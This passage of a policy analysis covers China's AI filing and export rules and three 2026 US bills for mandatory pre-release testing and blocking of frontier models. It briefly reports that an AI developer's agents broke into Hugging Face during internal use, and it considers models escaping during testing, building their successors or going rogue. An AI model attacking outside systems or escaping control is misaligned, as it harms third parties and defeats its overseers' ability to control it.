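The Measures set no fines. They refer officials to other laws, and where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, order a correction or suspend the service. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations. Criminal law also applies. *人工智能月刊（2026.01.01-2026.01.31）* (2026), a digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, notes that in January 2026 a court heard an appeal in China's first case where an AI provider was criminally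 convicted over pornographic content.

The regulator also runs enforcement campaigns. In the first phase of one in 2026, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊（2026.07.01-2026.07.31）* (2026). The product total is more than six times the number of services and apps on the register at the end of October. This suggests that a large part of the market operates outside the review, though the total doesn't show how many of those products had skipped filing.

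### Open weights, foreign customers and business use

The filing duty applies to services for the public in mainland China. A company that publishes a model's weights without running a chatbot has no service to file. The Measures also do not cover a model offered only abroad, a bank's internal assistant, or a developer's own use of an unreleased model. They would not have required a Chinese developer to file the kind of unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

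The gap is largest for open weights, because Chinese developers publish some of the strongest open models in the world. Most of these developers also run a chatbot in China and have to file it, but that review concerns the service, and people who download the weights can retrain them. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has the power to stop such releases, and so must have judged the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He suspects that officials aren't very worried about dissidents using open models, because reaching many people online in China already involves identity checks and surveillance. He thinks a hacking threat to China is more likely to change their minds.

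The government has started to monitor AI exports. In July 2026, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to top models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Since that day, companies have had to register before selling a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there.

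The proposal covers large models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, those with over two trillion parameters, and those in the global top ten for capability, according to a state-linked social media account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could release open models. Foreigners' use of a Chinese model through an app or website does not count as an export because the technology stays with the company, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

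The export registration gives Beijing something like advance notice of open-weight releases, but it is not a safety review. It mainly covers who is exporting what, to whom, for what use and at what price. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce promises near-automatic approval for open-source releases. Hacking technology is the exception. The ministry proposes to ban exports of technology for AI-driven malicious code and to restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. Neither rule would stop a company from using such a model in China.

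### Changes after filing

Developers update their models every few months, sometimes substantially. The standard requires providers to repeat their safety assessment after an important update and keep the results, but they do this in-house. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were on the register.

Some companies may have filed an updated model as a new service. Others go back to the regulator, as Apple did in November when it completed a filing to extend its AI features to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Still, with one change in two months, many people in China are probably using models that differ from the ones officials tested.

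### Review at scale, and censorship at scale

China's experience suggests that governments can review AI models before release. Its officials have cleared more than a thousand services, recently at over two a day. The pass marks are public, and the test includes questions that models must answer, which puts some limit on excessive caution. The review has not stopped Chinese developers from getting close enough to the frontier that American senators worry about US companies losing customers to them.

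Providers in China do much of the assessment themselves, and they can score thousands of answers with software and a few reviewers. Testing whether a model can attack a network takes far more skill and time. China has shown that a government can process many applications, but not that anyone could run serious hacking or biology tests on that many models. A licensing scheme limited to the few strongest models would not need to test that many.

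The censorship objection is more serious. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* interprets the standards as a response to leaders' fear of content the Communist Party finds objectionable. A company that needs officials' approval to launch can't easily refuse to suppress criticism of the government. The officials' test questions are secret, so the safe choice is to censor more than the published rules require. The standard discourages such excess censorship only for the topics in its must-answer question bank, and the provider writes those questions. CSET questions how closely companies follow the standards as they rush to launch, and notes that the standards body has become slower to publish its work.

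Censorship is one of the main purposes of this system. Pre-release testing doesn't have to involve censorship, since a test of whether a model can build a working cyberattack has no political content. But a regulator that can block a launch can use that power as easily for censorship as for safety. A country that wanted the safety tests without the censorship would need a narrow legal list of dangers, published reasons for each refusal, and courts willing to overrule the regulator, none of which the Chinese system has.

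## The 2026 bills in Congress for mandatory testing

American law has no general requirement for government approval before an AI model's release, but three proposals in late 2026 would let the government keep dangerous models off the market. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require government approval before each release of an advanced model. Two House proposals, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would instead let the government block particular models. Congress had passed none of the three by early December.

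### From one bipartisan draft to three bills

Two days after Trump signed his June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have had to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models, and report serious incidents to CAISI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also have written CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

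CAISI would have licensed private "independent verification organisations" to monitor developers continuously and report back at least twice a year. If one of them found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains. The penalty would have been $1 million per violation, the same as California's maximum.

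Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, thought this was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but still worse than having none. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he objected to how much state law it would have preempted.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It used the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, shows that it classified developers by their and their affiliates' spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Unlike California's revenue test, this spending test could cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

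Trahan released a revision in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision sets a federal minimum for AI rules and adds AI that builds its own successors as a new category of catastrophic risk. The same week, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. A discussion draft followed in early December.

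### What each bill would require

The AI policy newsletter Transformer, which openly favours strong rules, compared the three bills on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The article found that all three have the same basic structure: a regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a government power to block dangerous models.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
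|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Trahan (D) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Before release | Government approval | Government tests, and compliance with federal safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block | The government can refuse approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | The government can block a dangerous model |
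| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Of the bills, Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy's would regulate the most of what developers do internally. Evaluators would test a model before the developer could deploy it internally, so the bill covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. CAISI could also require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

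The outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have sought damages under such an act, whereas an incident report to California would have brought it no compensation. The outline also provides for civil penalties, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

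Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Eighteen months is a long time in AI development; Anthropic went from the first Mythos to Mythos 5.2 in seven months.

### Approval or a power to stop

The main difference between the bills is what happens if officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. Under FRONTIER, a developer can release its model unless the government intervenes. SAFE falls in between. It makes testing and federal standards compulsory, but blocking a release requires a decision by the Commerce Secretary.

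If models need approval before release, an understaffed regulator would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, and the companies waiting would complain loudly. If the regulator instead has only the power to stop a release, a backlog would let dangerous models out, and nobody may notice until one does harm. Congress could limit the delays by making approval automatic after a deadline, but a regulator that regularly missed the deadline would also let dangerous models out.

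Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed a form of approval in September 2025, through an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported that the bill would have barred developers from deploying an advanced system until they complied with the programme.

Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That is roughly right for the few models that officials held back in 2026, but a statute would normally give a developer that was refused approval a decision it could challenge in court. OpenAI had no such decision to challenge over GPT-5.6.

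### One model under three bills

Suppose that all three bills became law on 1 July 2027, and that a developer finishes a model on 1 March 2029. It wants its engineers to start using the model immediately and plans to sell it from 1 April. Suppose that testing takes three weeks and finds nothing alarming, and that MONITOR's regulator approves the model on 30 April. Assume also that MONITOR's approval covers only release, and that FRONTIER's verifiers don't delay internal use.

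| | Engineers can use the model from | Customers can use it from |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | 1 March | 30 April |
| SAFE | 22 March | 1 April |
| FRONTIER | 1 March | 1 April |

SAFE delays the engineers by three weeks but doesn't delay customers, while MONITOR delays customers but not the engineers. Which delay matters more depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals will use the model to hack banks, the delay for customers matters more. If the worry is that the model will escape during testing or speed up the building of its successor, the damage could be done in March, before customers have the model.

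If a tester finds on 25 March that the model can take over a hospital's network and that its safeguards are easy to get past, the regulator withholds approval under MONITOR. Under SAFE and FRONTIER, the government has a week to act before the planned release.

If the developer had finished the model a year earlier, in March 2028, most of SAFE would not yet have applied. The engineers could have started using the model at once, and the customers on 1 April 2028, unless the Commerce Secretary had issued an emergency order.

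### Senate talks and narrower bills

Senate negotiators discussed a different bargain in September. Their draft would have given AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cited Reuters. This was probably the bill that the Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. By October a deal seemed far off, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill between the election and January.

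In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles to guide legislation and executive action on "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Principles are easier to agree on than a bill, and they leave Cantwell free to support any of the three bills.

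Other members proposed bills that would each grant a single power. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. They introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Lieu's office. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the committee holding the FRONTIER Act, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

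The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on how much of their research AI is doing, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, announcing a bill to ban superintelligence, as Irwin (2026) noted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*.

### Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days

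In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

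Unlike the 30 days in Trump's June order, the wait applies to a use inside the company. In the example above, if the model were much stronger than its predecessor and the wait ran from 1 March, the developer could not use it to build the next model until some date between 30 April and 30 May. It could still sell the model on 1 April. Of the three bills, only SAFE has a similar provision, which lets CAISI set bounds on growth.

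Amodei has a lot at stake. Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, and its investors would much prefer a wait that applies to every competitor over one that Anthropic observes alone. An order with no set appeal process had also made two of the company's models unavailable for weeks in June. Neither fact makes the plan wrong, and self-interest alone doesn't easily explain why Anthropic would ask for a rule that slows its own research. But a company near the front of the field loses less from such a rule than one trying to catch up.

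### Does the First Amendment allow prior approval?

American courts are more suspicious of rules that require permission to speak, known as prior restraints, than of punishment after the speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system. The court held that a censor could refuse a film only if the censor bore the burden of proof and a judge could rule promptly. If releasing a model counts as speech, MONITOR's regulator would probably have to meet similar conditions.

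Courts have not settled whether it counts. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel found that export licensing of encryption source code was a prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules and the case ended without a final ruling on the point. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that computer code can be speech but allowed restrictions aimed at what the code does, in that case unlocking DVDs.

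Model weights are closer to the DVD program, because they are long lists of numbers that nobody publishes for people to read. A model's answers look more like speech, but in 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were speech.

The government's position also depends on what it tests. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court accepted a permit system for large events in parks without the full *Freedman* safeguards, because the permits did not depend on what people planned to say and officials had to follow adequate standards. A regulator could make a similar argument for testing whether a model can break into a network, but not for testing whether it spreads misinformation, where the regulator would probably lose. A licensing law limited to a short list of dangerous abilities, with a firm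 deadline and quick access to a judge, seems likely to survive, though no court has ruled on one.

SAFE and FRONTIER are easier to defend because the government would act against one model on evidence about that model. But an order that stops a release is still a restraint in advance, and the developer could argue that the government was suppressing speech.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

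David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Critics worry that large developers ask for expensive rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. These critics can point to OpenAI, which openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. Sacks is hardly neutral either, as a venture capitalist in an administration that has opposed most AI regulation.

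The thresholds partly address the objection, because a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations can also afford an evaluation. Regulatory capture could still happen less visibly, through the design of the tests. If former employees of the big labs write them, a developer that builds its models differently may fail for reasons unrelated to danger.

By contrast, NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, complained that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The complaint suggests that some companies expect the audits to have real effects.

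### Who could do the testing

All three bills depend on skilled testers, who are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that, under a similar federal plan from OpenAI, a mandatory test would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It also questioned the plan's reliance on private assessors, arguing that with about five frontier labs in the country, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

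If SAFE put 20 evaluators in each of five companies, it would need 100 people, about as many technical experts as AISI had in March 2026. Recruiting that many on government salaries would be hard but not unrealistic. The $100 million a year in the June draft would roughly equal AISI's budget.

Supporters of private verifiers reply that many of the necessary tests don't exist yet, and that competing firms will invent them faster than an agency would. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach, endorsed the July bill and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Competition can also lower standards. If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, strict verifiers lose business to lenient ones, much as credit-rating agencies before 2008 gave generous ratings to the banks that paid them. The government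 can revoke a bad verifier's licence, but it needs good testers of its own to identify bad verifiers.

SAFE has the better design for the next few years because there are so few companies to cover. Private verifiers would make more sense if dozens of developers crossed the threshold.

### Open weights and foreign developers

Whether a bill requires approval or gives officials the power to stop a model matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Officials can effectively stop such a model only before its release, so they need notice and test results by then. MONITOR guarantees that they decide before the release.

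No American bill can do much about a Chinese company that publishes weights from Hangzhou. The July version of FRONTIER covered any developer operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", but a company with no American office can ignore a fine. In AISI's July tests, the leading Chinese open models were only months behind at hacking. That gap is a reason to delay an American model briefly while defenders patch, but a weak reason to withhold it indefinitely, since the burden would fall on American developers of open models.

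It is also not obvious that an open model's original developer should be liable under SAFE if a stranger downloads and retrains the model, and it then attacks a hospital on its own.

### The Commerce Secretary's discretion

All three bills would give the power to block models to the Commerce Department, which took Fable 5 offline in June without publishing its evidence. People who distrust how the department acted then have good reason to hesitate before giving it stronger powers.

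Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer propose an emergency authority limited to a "serious and immediate danger" and promise due process. The June draft's mechanism was safer because a judge would have decided whether to block a model. A court would be slower than a secretary, but it can issue a temporary order within hours when the evidence is good.

The best argument for legislating despite the risk is that officials were already blocking models without a specific law. With a statute, a developer could at least cite the provision that the government had misapplied.

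### What the new Congress changes

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. All pending bills expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so MONITOR and FRONTIER will have to be reintroduced, as will SAFE if its sponsors introduce it before then. The bills' sponsors will be in the majority, and Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which would probably handle any such bill.

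Federal law is less likely to override state laws than it was in June, since none of the three Democratic-led proposals would override stronger state laws. In November, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs, so a developer could eventually have to satisfy both federal and California rules. Companies that wanted one national rule in exchange for accepting regulation have lost much of their bargaining power.

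The Democrats' majorities are too small for them to act alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. If every member votes, overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, though Trahan is still talking to Obernolte.

The timing is awkward for Democrats who support SAFE. If Trump signed it in July 2027, the 18-month delay would run until January 2029, the month his term ends. His Commerce Secretary would have the emergency power throughout, and the next administration would be the first to enforce most of the safety standards.
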